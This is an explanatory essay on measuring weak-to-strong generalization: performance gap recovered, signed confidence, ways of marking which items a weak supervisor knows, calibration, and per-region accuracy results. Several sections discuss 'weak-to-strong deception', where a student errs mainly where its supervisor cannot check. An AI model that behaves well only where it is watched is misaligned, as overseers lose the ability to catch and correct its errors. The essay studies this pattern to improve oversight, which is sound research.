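# Measuring Weak-to-Strong Divergence by What the Supervisor Knows

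## Why average accuracy does not show where a student goes wrong

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable machine-learning model with labels from a less capable one. Researchers study it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect to face with people as the weaker supervisor. If AI systems come to do work that people cannot reliably check, people will still have to supply the training feedback, and some of it will be wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company OpenAI, introduced the version that most later work follows.

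The procedure needs a task with known answers and two pretrained models, one small and one large. The researchers first fine-tune the small model, training it a little further on true labels for this task, to produce the supervisor. The supervisor then labels a fresh set of examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tune the large model on those labels, without showing it the true ones, to produce the student. For comparison, they also train a copy of the large model, called the ceiling model, on true labels to measure how well it can perform when its training labels are correct. They then test all three models on the same held-out examples.

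The usual summary of the outcome is a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test items correctly, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half the gap on language-classification tasks. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Any recovery is surprising, because the training pushes the student towards the supervisor's answers rather than the correct ones.

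Researchers still try to raise PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to raise it on a dataset of chat responses. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning published methods. The gain did not carry over to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement. But even a PGR of 0.97 shows only roughly how many items the student gets wrong, not which ones. If the ceiling model misses a fifth of the test items, a student with that score misses slightly more than a fifth, and may miss different items.

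A student could also score above the "ceiling", which is the accuracy of the large model trained on true labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports averages over 180 training runs in which the large model started at 75.1% accuracy. The supervisor scored 4.1 points above that starting level, the student 7.4, and the ceiling model 11.2. But the supervisor got some items right that the ceiling model got wrong, and counting every item that at least one of them got right puts the limit at 14.1 points above the start. Calculated from these averages, the student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.46, and a student that got all of those items right would have a PGR of about 1.4.

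### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two students can have the same accuracy, and therefore the same PGR, without making any of the same mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 items. The supervisor is confidently right on 50 of them, which form the supervisor-known region (researchers must choose the confidence threshold). The other 50 form the supervisor-unknown region, where the supervisor is right but unsure on 10 items and wrong on 40. As before, the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling model's is 80%.

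| | Errors on the 50 items the supervisor knows | Errors on the 50 items it does not know | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 30 | 0 | 70% | 0.5 |
| Student B | 0 | 30 | 70% | 0.5 |

A human supervisor who can check only the items they know would catch all 30 of Student A's errors and conclude that A is right 40% of the time. They would find no errors in Student B's answers. If they extrapolated from these checks, they would reject A and trust B completely, although the two are equally accurate overall and B is right on only 20 of the 50 items where nobody can correct it.

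Real students fall between these extremes, but the effect also appears in experiments. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) compared several training pipelines on a dataset of human judgements about harmless replies. Two of them trained the student in the same way but the supervisor differently. Their upper bounds on the student's average squared error were almost identical, at 0.174 and 0.170. This is a looser match than equal accuracy would be, because a bound limits the average error without measuring it. Yet in the first pipeline, 16.2% of the student's errors were confident ones on items where the supervisor was unsure, more than double the 7.3% in the second, and the two bounds do not show this difference.

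Theory gives a related warning about averages, this time about the supervisor's. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn by a linear rule, with squared error as the measure. In their main case, training amounts to projecting the labels onto the set of functions that the student can represent. The supervisor's error then splits into a part inside that set and a part at right angles to it. The student inherits the inside part in full and filters out the rest, so that

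student's error = error that would remain with perfect labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two imagined worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends entirely on whether the large component of the supervisors' error lies in a direction that the student can represent. The proof does not extend to fine-tuning a whole language model, where the result is no longer linear in the labels. It also covers how much of the supervisors' error passes to the student, but not which inputs that error affects. To find those inputs, researchers need to take a measurement on each test item.

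### Preference pairs and signed confidence

Most experiments that make this measurement use preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate answers, one of which people have judged better. The prompt might ask how to get onto a neighbour's wifi, with one answer suggesting asking the neighbour and the other explaining how to break the password. The model has to pick the better answer. Developers use such pairs to train reward models, whose scores for a chat assistant's answers guide its training. For example, *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) divided 12,000 pairs about harmlessness equally between training on true labels, training on the supervisor's labels, and testing.

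A model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the two scores becomes a probability through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

signed confidence = σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

Signed confidence is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores. It is 0.75 when the better answer leads by 1.1, 0.90 when it leads by 2.2, and 0.25 when it trails by 1.1. It is called "signed" because it always refers to the answer known to be correct. If a model is 90% sure of a wrong answer, its confidence in the everyday sense is 0.9, but its signed confidence is 0.1. A value above 0.5 means the model is right, and the distance from 0.5 measures how firmly it favors its answer. Computing signed confidence requires the true label. On tasks with a single question and two possible labels, it is the probability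 that the model gives to the true label, so no pair of scores is needed.

The scores themselves come from two sources, and this affects how to read the result. Burns and colleagues used reward models, which have a final layer that outputs one number per answer, and so did Yang and colleagues in their first experiments. In their later experiments Yang and colleagues scored each answer by the average log-probability that a language model gives to its tokens (words or pieces of words), and Osooli and colleagues did the same. Averaging keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long. It also gives the formula a simple meaning. Write g for the typical probability of a token in an answer, taken as a geometric mean. The signed confidence is then

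g(better) / (g(better) + g(worse))

A language model's confidence reaches 0.75 only when the typical token of the better answer is three times as probable as that of the worse one. Typical probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 give a confidence of only 0.55. A language model can therefore rank most pairs correctly while its confidence rarely moves far from 0.5, so its 0.75 is not directly comparable with a reward model's 0.75.

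### An early split by the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues already looked behind the average in 2023, though without using confidence. They measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer, and they reported it separately for inputs where the supervisor was right and inputs where it was wrong. On a task with two possible answers these figures fix the student's accuracy exactly. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, p the agreement where the supervisor is right, and q the agreement where it is wrong. Then

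student accuracy = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − q)

With w = 0.6, a student reaches 70% if it gets everything right that the supervisor got right and copies three quarters of the supervisor's mistakes (p = 1, q = 0.75). A second student also reaches 70% if it copies only three eighths of the mistakes but misses a quarter of the items the supervisor got right (p = 0.75, q = 0.375). All of the first student's errors are copied from the supervisor, but only half of the second student's are.

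With plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisor at a high rate, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This is a sign of copying, because a student that was always right would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, and any agreement above that level has to come from shared mistakes. But larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did, especially on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. The reward-modelling data showed a similar pattern. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels it trains on. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the label. Agreement fell significantly, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

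Burns and colleagues suggest that large students leave so many errors uncopied because pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. A 2025 forum post, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the model to a student with a textbook full of typos. The student considers only grammatical sentences, cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Theorists have proposed more specific causes, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts into greater capacity in the student, heavier or different regularisation (constraints that keep a model from fitting its labels too closely), and stopping training before the student absorbs the errors.

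The forum post also argues that the effect cannot last, because a strong enough student with enough data should learn to predict the typos too. Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend across model sizes, but their results give the argument some support. On the reward-modelling data, when the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to drop well before the end of a single pass through the training set, as the student fitted the supervisor's mistakes. They add that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas the students in their experiments had not been pretrained to imitate small models. Human errors may therefore be easier to copy than the errors in these experiments, and it would be risky to assume that larger students will copy less when the supervisor is a person.

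Splitting the supervisor's answers into right and wrong is also too coarse for finding errors that the supervisor would miss. The split treats a correct answer given with 0.51 confidence the same as one given with 0.99. In the invented test above, the supervisor was right but unsure on 10 items. If the student got one of those wrong, it would count as an error where the supervisor was right, even though a supervisor that is close to guessing can hardly be relied on to catch it.

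Yang and colleagues sorted the test items by confidence instead. They used the term "weak-to-strong deception" for a student that behaves well where the supervisor knows the answer and badly where it does not, and Osooli and colleagues kept the word "deception" for their own scores. In this literature, the word refers to a pattern of errors, and the scores do not measure intent. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research defines deceptive alignment much more strictly. Under its definition, the system must have misaligned goals and must strategically mislead people because it understands that they could otherwise stop it. A table of confidences and errors cannot establish either condition. Bad labels may be enough to produce the pattern. When Yang and colleagues trained students on the supervisor's labels with no conflicting goal, they still found errors on items that the strong model knew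 and the supervisor did not. They conceded that they could not fully separate active deception from the effect of the supervisor's wrong labels on those items.

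## Deciding which inputs the supervisor knows

To score a student's errors by region, researchers need a rule that assigns each test item to the supervisor-known or supervisor-unknown region. Published rules differ on whether the supervisor must be correct, confident or both, so two rules can assign the same item to different regions.

### The candidate rules

The simplest rule counts an item as known if the supervisor answers it correctly. It needs only the supervisor's answer and the true label, with no threshold to choose. Goel and colleagues used it to split their test data into four parts, according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were each right or wrong. Its weakness is that it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. On a task with two possible answers, a supervisor that guessed at random would be counted as knowing about half the items.

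Yang and colleagues count an item as known only if the supervisor's signed confidence reaches a threshold T, which they set to 0.75. The supervisor must therefore be both right and fairly sure, which excludes most lucky guesses. This rule requires the supervisor's probabilities as well as the true labels. Yang and colleagues follow earlier work in inferring knowledge from confidence, but give no particular reason for choosing 0.75.

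Osooli and colleagues instead mark the items on which the supervisor is unsure. Their uncertainty band contains every item whose signed confidence is within τ of 0.5, and in their main results τ is 0.25. Swapping the two answers would turn a confidence of 0.6 into 0.4, which is just as far from 0.5, so researchers can find the band without knowing which answer is correct. They still need true labels to tell which of the student's answers are errors. The supervisor doesn't know all the items outside the band, because it is confidently wrong on some of them.

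For questions with open answers, such as where a person was born, researchers can ask the model many times and count how often it is right. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) introduced a detailed version of this method, called SliCK, which asks each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer, produced by always taking the most probable next token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. A fact is HighlyKnown if every greedy answer is right and MaybeKnown if only some are. It is WeaklyKnown if no greedy answer is right but at least one sampled answer is, and Unknown if no answer is right.

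These categories do not settle which facts should count as known. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applied the scheme with 20 prompts and found 46.6% of the facts HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown, 5.3% WeaklyKnown and 15.8% Unknown. The known region would cover 47% of the facts if it included only HighlyKnown ones, and 84% if it included everything except Unknown. Both shares are probably inflated, because the study kept only types of fact for which more than 30% of the facts were HighlyKnown. A cut-off in between, such as requiring most of the model's answers to be correct, is an obvious compromise, though SliCK does not use one.

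Counting answers requires no access to probabilities, so it would also work for a human supervisor or a model whose developer keeps the probabilities private. However, at 170 answers per item, a test set of 4,000 items requires 680,000 answers, and collecting fewer per item makes the count unreliable. If a supervisor has a 60% chance of being right each time it answers an item, the majority of 17 answers will be wrong on about one in five such items. When a model already outputs a probability for each of two possible answers, counting adds little, because the share of right answers only estimates that probability.

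Researchers also need to test the supervisor after its own fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model produces the labels and fine-tuning can change what a model knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts by about 13 points, to roughly 80%.

A trained classifier can replace repeated questioning. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a model to predict whether it could answer a given question. They call the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". For each question in a training set with true labels, they sampled an answer from the model and marked the question IK if the answer was right and IDK ("I don't know") if it was wrong. They added an output layer with two classes and fine-tuned the whole model on these marks. They counted a question as known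 if its P(IK) was above 0.8. Once trained, the classifier needs no true labels, and it generalized from science questions to reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and mathematics.

This classifier predicts which inputs the strong model knows. Lang and colleagues wanted to train the strong model on its own answers wherever it didn't need the supervisor's. To identify which inputs the supervisor knows, researchers would have to train a similar classifier on the supervisor's answers.

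The published examples also make it unclear what the classifier has learned. Each is a question with a proposed answer, and the model has to judge whether that answer is right. The three examples that score 99.6% all propose a correct answer, such as cancer for the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. The three that score about 13% all propose a near miss, such as "acid snow" for what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. Lang and colleagues describe the low scorers as harder problems. Six examples are too few to be sure, but P(IK) may partly track whether the proposed answer looks right rather than whether the model can judge it.

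### The rules on one axis

All these rules except the trained classifier fit on a single axis, the supervisor's signed confidence from 0 to 1. Setting τ = 0.25 divides the axis into four parts. In the invented test of 100 items, the supervisor was confidently right on 50 and right but unsure on 10. Suppose that of the 40 it got wrong, it was unsure on 25 and confident on 15.

| | Confidently wrong (0 to 0.25) | Unsure and wrong (0.25 to 0.5) | Barely right (0.5 to 0.75) | Confidently right (0.75 to 1) |
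|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the example | 15 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Answer is correct | unknown | unknown | known | known |
| Right in most sampled answers | unknown | unknown | known | known |
| Signed confidence of at least 0.75 | unknown | unknown | unknown | known |
| Uncertainty band, τ = 0.25 | outside | inside | inside | outside |

Apart from sampling noise, a majority of sampled answers gives the same result as a single correct answer. P(IK) has no fixed place on the axis because it is a prediction about the supervisor's answer. A confidently wrong supervisor could get a high or a low P(IK), depending on whether the classifier has learned to detect such mistakes.

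Yang and colleagues' unknown region combines three dissimilar groups, which total 50 items in the example: those on which the supervisor is barely right, unsure and wrong, or confidently wrong. Osooli and colleagues' broad condition, used for a secondary score, covers every item where the supervisor's signed confidence is below 0.5 + τ. If T = 0.5 + τ, as when T = 0.75 and τ = 0.25, this is exactly Yang and colleagues' unknown region. Osooli and colleagues' blind-spot condition keeps only the 35 items in the uncertainty band and excludes the 15 on which the supervisor is confidently wrong.

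Whether to remove the items that the supervisor gets confidently wrong depends on what the score is for. The supervisor would mark a student's error on these items as correct, so anyone who wants to know how many errors get past the supervisor should keep them. But these errors are weak evidence that a student goes wrong where it is left unchecked, because the supervisor taught them. Although the student never trains on the test items, a supervisor that firmly prefers the password-breaking answer in one pair probably does the same in similar training pairs, where the student can pick up the preference. Osooli and colleagues therefore remove these items from their main score, to separate inherited errors from errors in the supervisor's blind spots.

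How well this works depends on what the supervisor passes on to the student. In Yang and colleagues' reward-model experiments, the student is trained to match the supervisor's probability. If the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, the student learns a firm error, but at 0.45 it learns only a slight one. In their later experiments, and in all of Osooli and colleagues' pipelines, the student learns only which answer the supervisor chose, so 0.45 and 0.05 produce the same wrong label. In the example, the uncertainty band would still contain 25 items with such labels. Counting the student's errors on these items separately from its errors on the 10 that the supervisor gets barely right would show how much of the blind-spot score could come from wrong labels.

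### Adding what the strong model knows

An error on a question the supervisor is unsure about is unremarkable if the strong model cannot answer it either. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the threshold of 0.75 to both the supervisor and the ceiling model, which divides the test items into four regions. They also state the order in which these regions should lose accuracy when training adds a second goal that conflicts with the supervisor's, such as helpfulness when the supervisor is teaching harmlessness.

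| Expected order of loss | Strong model | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not know | does not know | Both models are uncertain here |
| 2 | does not know | knows | The strong model is easily swayed, and the supervisor can notice |
| 3 | knows | knows | The supervisor can notice |
| 4 | knows | does not know | Success here is the main gain from weak-to-strong training, and the supervisor cannot notice its loss |

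A well-behaved student should lose accuracy in this order, but Yang and colleagues do not derive the order from a model of training. Two principles explain most of it: the student should lose accuracy first where the strong model is unsure, and losses should occur on inputs the supervisor knows. The first two rows are an exception. The strong model is unsure in both, so the second principle would put the row the supervisor knows first, but Yang and colleagues start with the row where both models are unsure. This choice does not affect their deception score, which counts only losses in the last row.

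Both boundaries come from models trained on the same 4,000 true labels. Yang and colleagues say they wanted the strong model's training to match the supervisor's. A difference in the two models' confidence therefore cannot come from one having had worse labels.

Using a student to set the strong model's boundary would cause further problems. If the boundary came from the student being scored, the strong-known regions could never contain any of its errors, because an error means a signed confidence below 0.5 and a known item needs at least 0.75. The reference student trains on the supervisor's labels without the conflicting goal, and wrong labels lower its confidence in the true answers. If the boundary came from this student, items that the strong model could have learned to answer would drop out of the strong-known regions, so the supervisor's mistakes would help determine which of the scored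 student's mistakes count.

The drawback of using the ceiling model is that a different model, the student, makes the errors. Yang and colleagues give an example where the user asks for ways to steal electricity, and the better answer suggests legal ways to afford energy. The supervisor, a GPT-2 model, has a signed confidence of 0.43, and the ceiling model, Mistral-7B, has 0.99. The item therefore belongs to the last region (a table in the paper labels the 0.99 "Strong-Unknown", but the text is correct). The reference student has only 0.53, and the student with the added helpfulness goal has 0.30.

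The student's wrong answer is a large departure from the ceiling model, which was almost certain of the correct answer (0.99), but a small one from the reference student, which barely got it right (0.53). Each probability is a sigmoid of the difference between the two answers' scores, so the drops to the student's 0.30 can be compared by how much that difference has to change. The drop from 0.99 takes a change of more than 5, while the drop from 0.53 takes only about 1, so a slight influence from the conflicting goal may have been enough to make the student answer wrongly.

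Osooli and colleagues do not use a ceiling model, which saves a training run on the large model. They use the student's own confidence in place of the strong model's knowledge, and count an error only if the student's signed confidence is below 0.5 − τ. This picks out confident mistakes, but it cannot show whether the strong model could have answered correctly.

### Why 0.75 has no fixed meaning

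A confidence of 0.75 generally does not mean the same thing for both models, because the scale depends on how researchers trained each model and how they compute the score. Drawing four regions with one threshold ignores this difference.

Yang and colleagues trained most of their language models with SimPO, a method that raises the average log-probability per token of the better answer relative to the worse one. In their measure, a signed confidence of 0.75 requires the better answer to lead by ln 3, or about 1.1 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural.) SimPO's training objective does not use this plain difference, however. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, it multiplies the lead by a constant β and subtracts a target margin γ:

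probability used in training = σ(β × lead per token − γ)

Yang and colleagues trained with β = 2 and γ = 1 but left both constants out when they measured confidence. A lead of 1.1 nats per token gives a confidence of 0.75 in their measure and would give 0.90 if they had included β. The 0.75 boundary would then fall at a lead of 0.55 nats, where the typical token of the better answer is only 1.7 times as probable as that of the worse one, instead of three times. Including γ as well would lower the 0.90 to 0.77, but only because the two constants nearly cancel at this lead. At a lead of 0.5 nats, including both would lower the confidence from 0.62 to 0.50, and at 2 nats it would raise it from 0.88 to 0.95. No version is the correct one, because β and γ are training settings and do not measure what the model knows.

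The settings also change the trained model. *SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, found that a larger γ spreads the leads over a wider range. This can move more items past the 0.75 threshold. Part of this may be real improvement, because accuracy on held-out pairs also rose with γ, but the threshold alone cannot separate better knowledge from a wider spread.

The problem is easier to see with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Yang and colleagues also tried. DPO uses the total log-probability of an answer, and these totals are so large that nearly every confidence would be close to 0 or 1, so they divided the totals by a constant, which they set to 50. If the better answer in a pair leads by 80 nats, dividing by 50 gives 1.6 and a confidence of 0.83, so the supervisor counts as knowing the item, but dividing by 100 would give 0.8 and a confidence of 0.69, so it would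 not.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the constant affects the confidences, but argue that changing it is equivalent to choosing a different threshold. This is correct if both models use the same constant. For example, a threshold of 0.75 with a constant of 100 selects the same items as a threshold of 0.90 with a constant of 50. But they tested only thresholds from 0.70 to 0.85, which does not cover even this doubling of the constant, and they ran those tests on reward models and SimPO, not on DPO.

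Using totals also lets answer length affect the result. Suppose every token in both answers has a log-probability of −1, and the better answer is 40 tokens long and the worse one 120. The better answer's total is 80 nats higher, so the supervisor again counts as knowing the item, with a confidence of 0.83. The SimPO measure would give exactly 0.5, because the averages per token are equal. If the lengths were swapped, the supervisor would count as confidently wrong, at 0.17. Yang and colleagues concede that their measure may have a length bias, which they regard as inherent to DPO.

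A band of fixed width is no safer than a fixed threshold. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of Osooli and colleagues' two datasets of safety judgements, the supervisors' confidences had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, so a band of 0.25 on each side of 0.5 reaches about two standard deviations each way. If the confidences follow a bell curve around 0.5, about 95% of the test items lie inside the band, and the supervisor knows only 2% to 3% of them all. The paper reports the same standard deviations for the other dataset, HH-RLHF, but the confidences there cannot follow such a curve. The curve would make a supervisor confidently wrong on about 2% of the items, while the paper's two deception scores imply at least 12% for one supervisor. The band therefore removes very little on PKU-SafeRLHF and a substantial group on HH-RLHF.

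Further training can also change how often the same model is right above a given confidence threshold. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. They measured confidence, again, as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model's own answer. By their counts, when confidence was at least 0.95, the base version of Qwen3-8B was right 97% of the time and the tuned version 74%. The tuned version also gave more than three times as many answers at this level, so confident errors rose 35-fold, from 50 to 1,768. Across the five pairs of models, the increase ranged from 10-fold to 35-fold. The chat format explains some of the increase, but when both versions in three model families received the same plain prompts, the tuned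 models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

These were open questions, not preference pairs, so the effect may differ in size in weak-to-strong experiments. But Osooli and colleagues' supervisors also differ in their training. Some learned by imitating preferred answers, and others through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are predicted to prefer. When the same band gives different results for these supervisors, they may know different things, or their confidences may be on different scales.

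Sampling several answers avoids this problem only if researchers check the answers against the truth. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently answered wrong, and in 68.4% of cases the model kept giving the same false answer. A rule based only on agreement among the answers would count these items as known. Huang and colleagues also tested a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it separated right from wrong answers fairly well in base models, scoring 0.78, but scored only 0.51 in tuned models.

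### Calibration and quantile cut-offs

One remedy is to make the confidences match how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, 80% are correct. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

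Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 70% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the models Huang and colleagues tested, the ECE was 0.018 in the base version and 0.262 in the tuned version.

Even a perfectly calibrated supervisor is confidently wrong on some items. Calibration concerns the answer it prefers, so when it gives that answer a probability of 0.75, it is wrong a quarter of the time. Its signed confidence on those items is 0.25, because signed confidence measures its confidence in the correct answer. Calibration only makes the number of such items predictable.

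The usual way to calibrate a trained model is temperature scaling. Researchers divide every difference between two scores by a single number t, so the confidence becomes σ(difference / t), and choose the t that best fits a separate set of labelled items. A t above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5, and a t below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. The model's accuracy stays the same because its preferred answers don't change.

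Yang and colleagues set their constant of 50, in effect a temperature, by hand and applied it to every model. Suppose the supervisor is right on 75% of items where its preferred answer leads by 55 nats, and the ceiling model is right on 75% of items where its preferred answer leads by 110 nats. With a constant of 50 for both, the supervisor's confidence is 0.75 and the ceiling model's is 0.90, although they are equally reliable on these items. Dividing the lead by 50 for the supervisor and by 100 for the ceiling model gives both a confidence of 0.75.

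But a single temperature corrects a model's confidence only on average. A supervisor that is overconfident about some subjects and underconfident about others stays that way after scaling. Huang and colleagues found this kind of unevenness, with confident errors most frequent for moderately obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Temperature scaling also cannot remove the length bias in DPO totals, because it divides every total by the same number regardless of answer length.

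The other remedy is to fix the share of items that count as known, which then determines the threshold. For example, researchers might count the half of the test items with the supervisor's highest signed confidence as known. Multiplying or dividing every score difference by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged, so β, the constant of 50 and the temperature no longer affect which items count as known. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, used a quantile cut-off of this kind to count a fixed percentage of samples as low-confidence for the supervisor.

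Burns and colleagues had already used an adaptive threshold, to turn the student's probabilities into definite answers rather than to mark what the student knew. They set it so that exactly half of each batch lay above it, which matched the balance between the two classes in their data. The extra training term then used the definite answers to reinforce the student's own predictions.

Fixing the share also hides differences in how much supervisors know. If the share is half, a supervisor that is right on 60% of the items and one that is right on 90% would both be counted as knowing half of them. If the share is larger than the supervisor's accuracy, the known region will include items the supervisor gets wrong. With an accuracy of 60% and a share of 70%, there would be 10 such items in every 100. If researchers rank items by confidence in the preferred answer instead of signed confidence,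 confidently wrong items can enter the known region at any share.

A calibrated threshold suits comparisons between supervisors of different ability, because the known region can be larger for a supervisor that knows more. A quantile cut-off suits comparisons between training methods, because it prevents a change in the scale of confidence from moving items across the boundary. It also keeps the regions the same size, which matters because a larger unknown region contains more of a student's errors even if they fall at random.

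## Scoring accuracy separately in each region

The simplest way to score a student by region is to measure its accuracy in each one. Burns and colleagues split the test inputs by whether the supervisor was right. Goel and colleagues added the ceiling model, which gives four regions: supervisor and ceiling model both right, only the ceiling model right, only the supervisor right, and both wrong. The student's errors where only the ceiling model is right matter most, because they are avoidable and the supervisor would miss them.

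### Results for 12 pairs of models

Goel and colleagues used four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and three strong models of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks with two possible labels each, such as science questions and the sentiment of tweets, for a total of 180 training runs.

They randomly split each task's training examples in half. The supervisor and the ceiling model learned from true labels on the first half, and the supervisor then labelled the second half for the student. The table shows the student's percentage accuracy on test items, averaged over the 15 tasks.

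| Supervisor | Student | Both right | Only ceiling model right | Only supervisor right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 97.4 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 12.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1 | 75.0 | 34.9 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 72.3 | 40.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-9B | 97.1 | 69.4 | 47.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.4 | 73.3 | 36.9 | 11.6 |
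| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 96.5 | 72.1 | 39.6 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-9B | 97.6 | 71.0 | 46.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.5 | 77.2 | 36.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 73.4 | 41.7 | 13.8 |
| Phi-2 | Gemma-2-9B | 97.3 | 67.9 | 50.2 | 12.3 |
| Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.3 | 71.1 | 44.2 | 11.6 |
| Phi-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.4 | 69.0 | 44.2 | 11.5 |
| **Average** | | **97.2** | **71.9** | **42.2** | **12.2** |

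The paper lists the Llama supervisor as the 1B version, but the 3B version appears in the results, and Goel and colleagues say they dropped the 1B model. They also dropped two other small supervisors, because training on these models' labels made the student worse on some tasks. The averages therefore leave out the least useful supervisors.

There are only two labels, so where the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree, the student has to agree with one of them. It agreed with the supervisor on 42.2% of the items where the supervisor was right and on 28.1% of those where the supervisor was wrong. Gemma students followed the supervisor most often (47% and 30%) and Qwen students least often (38% and 26%). The students that gained more from the supervisor's correct answers also repeated more of its mistakes.

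The student copied the supervisor more on the examples it had trained on. Neither the supervisor nor the ceiling model had seen this half of the data, so Goel and colleagues could divide it into the same four regions. In the region where only the ceiling model was right, the student was wrong on 44% of these examples, compared with 28% of the test items.

### Why students are sometimes right when both models are wrong

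Students were right on about 12% of the items that both other models got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute much of this to chance. When they fine-tuned the models on true labels from the other half of the training data, 10% to 11% of the predictions changed. Because there are only two labels, changing a wrong prediction makes it right.

Changes of this size also occur in other fields. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on different random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine datasets, the two classifiers' accuracies differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but the classifiers disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the exact figures may not apply to language models.

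A flip rate of 11% is more than enough to explain the 12%. If retraining leaves accuracy unchanged, half of the flips turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is 5.5 items in 100. The ceiling model gets about 14 items in 100 wrong, so retraining it would correct about 40% of its mistakes. Items that the supervisor also got wrong are probably harder, so they should flip less often than that.

The same calculation weakens one of Goel and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that the student's 42.2% accuracy where only the supervisor was right must come from knowledge the supervisor passed on. But a strong model retrained on true labels, without any supervisor, might correct a similar share of these items. The flip rate covers small and large models together, and large ones may flip less, so some of the 42.2% could still be real transfer. The student's 59% accuracy in this region on the training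 examples is better evidence of transfer.

### A baseline for claims of selective misbehaviour

None of these students had a conflicting goal, but they failed on 28.1% of the items that only the ceiling model got right, ten times the 2.8% failure rate where both models were right. So ordinary training on a supervisor's labels already concentrates errors where the supervisor fails. If a student with a conflicting goal failed on 35% of the items in this region and a reference student failed on 28%, only the extra 7 percentage points could be due to the conflicting goal.

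Copied mistakes may not account for the whole 28%. Items that the supervisor gets wrong tend to be harder, and retraining probably flips more predictions on hard items. But flips from retraining alone would leave the student about as accurate as the ceiling model, and the student is 3.8 points less accurate. Training a second ceiling model on true labels for the student's half of the data would help separate the two causes. Its failure rate in the region would be the part due to retraining, and the rest of the 28% would be due to the supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues retrained on that half, but they report only the overall flip rate.

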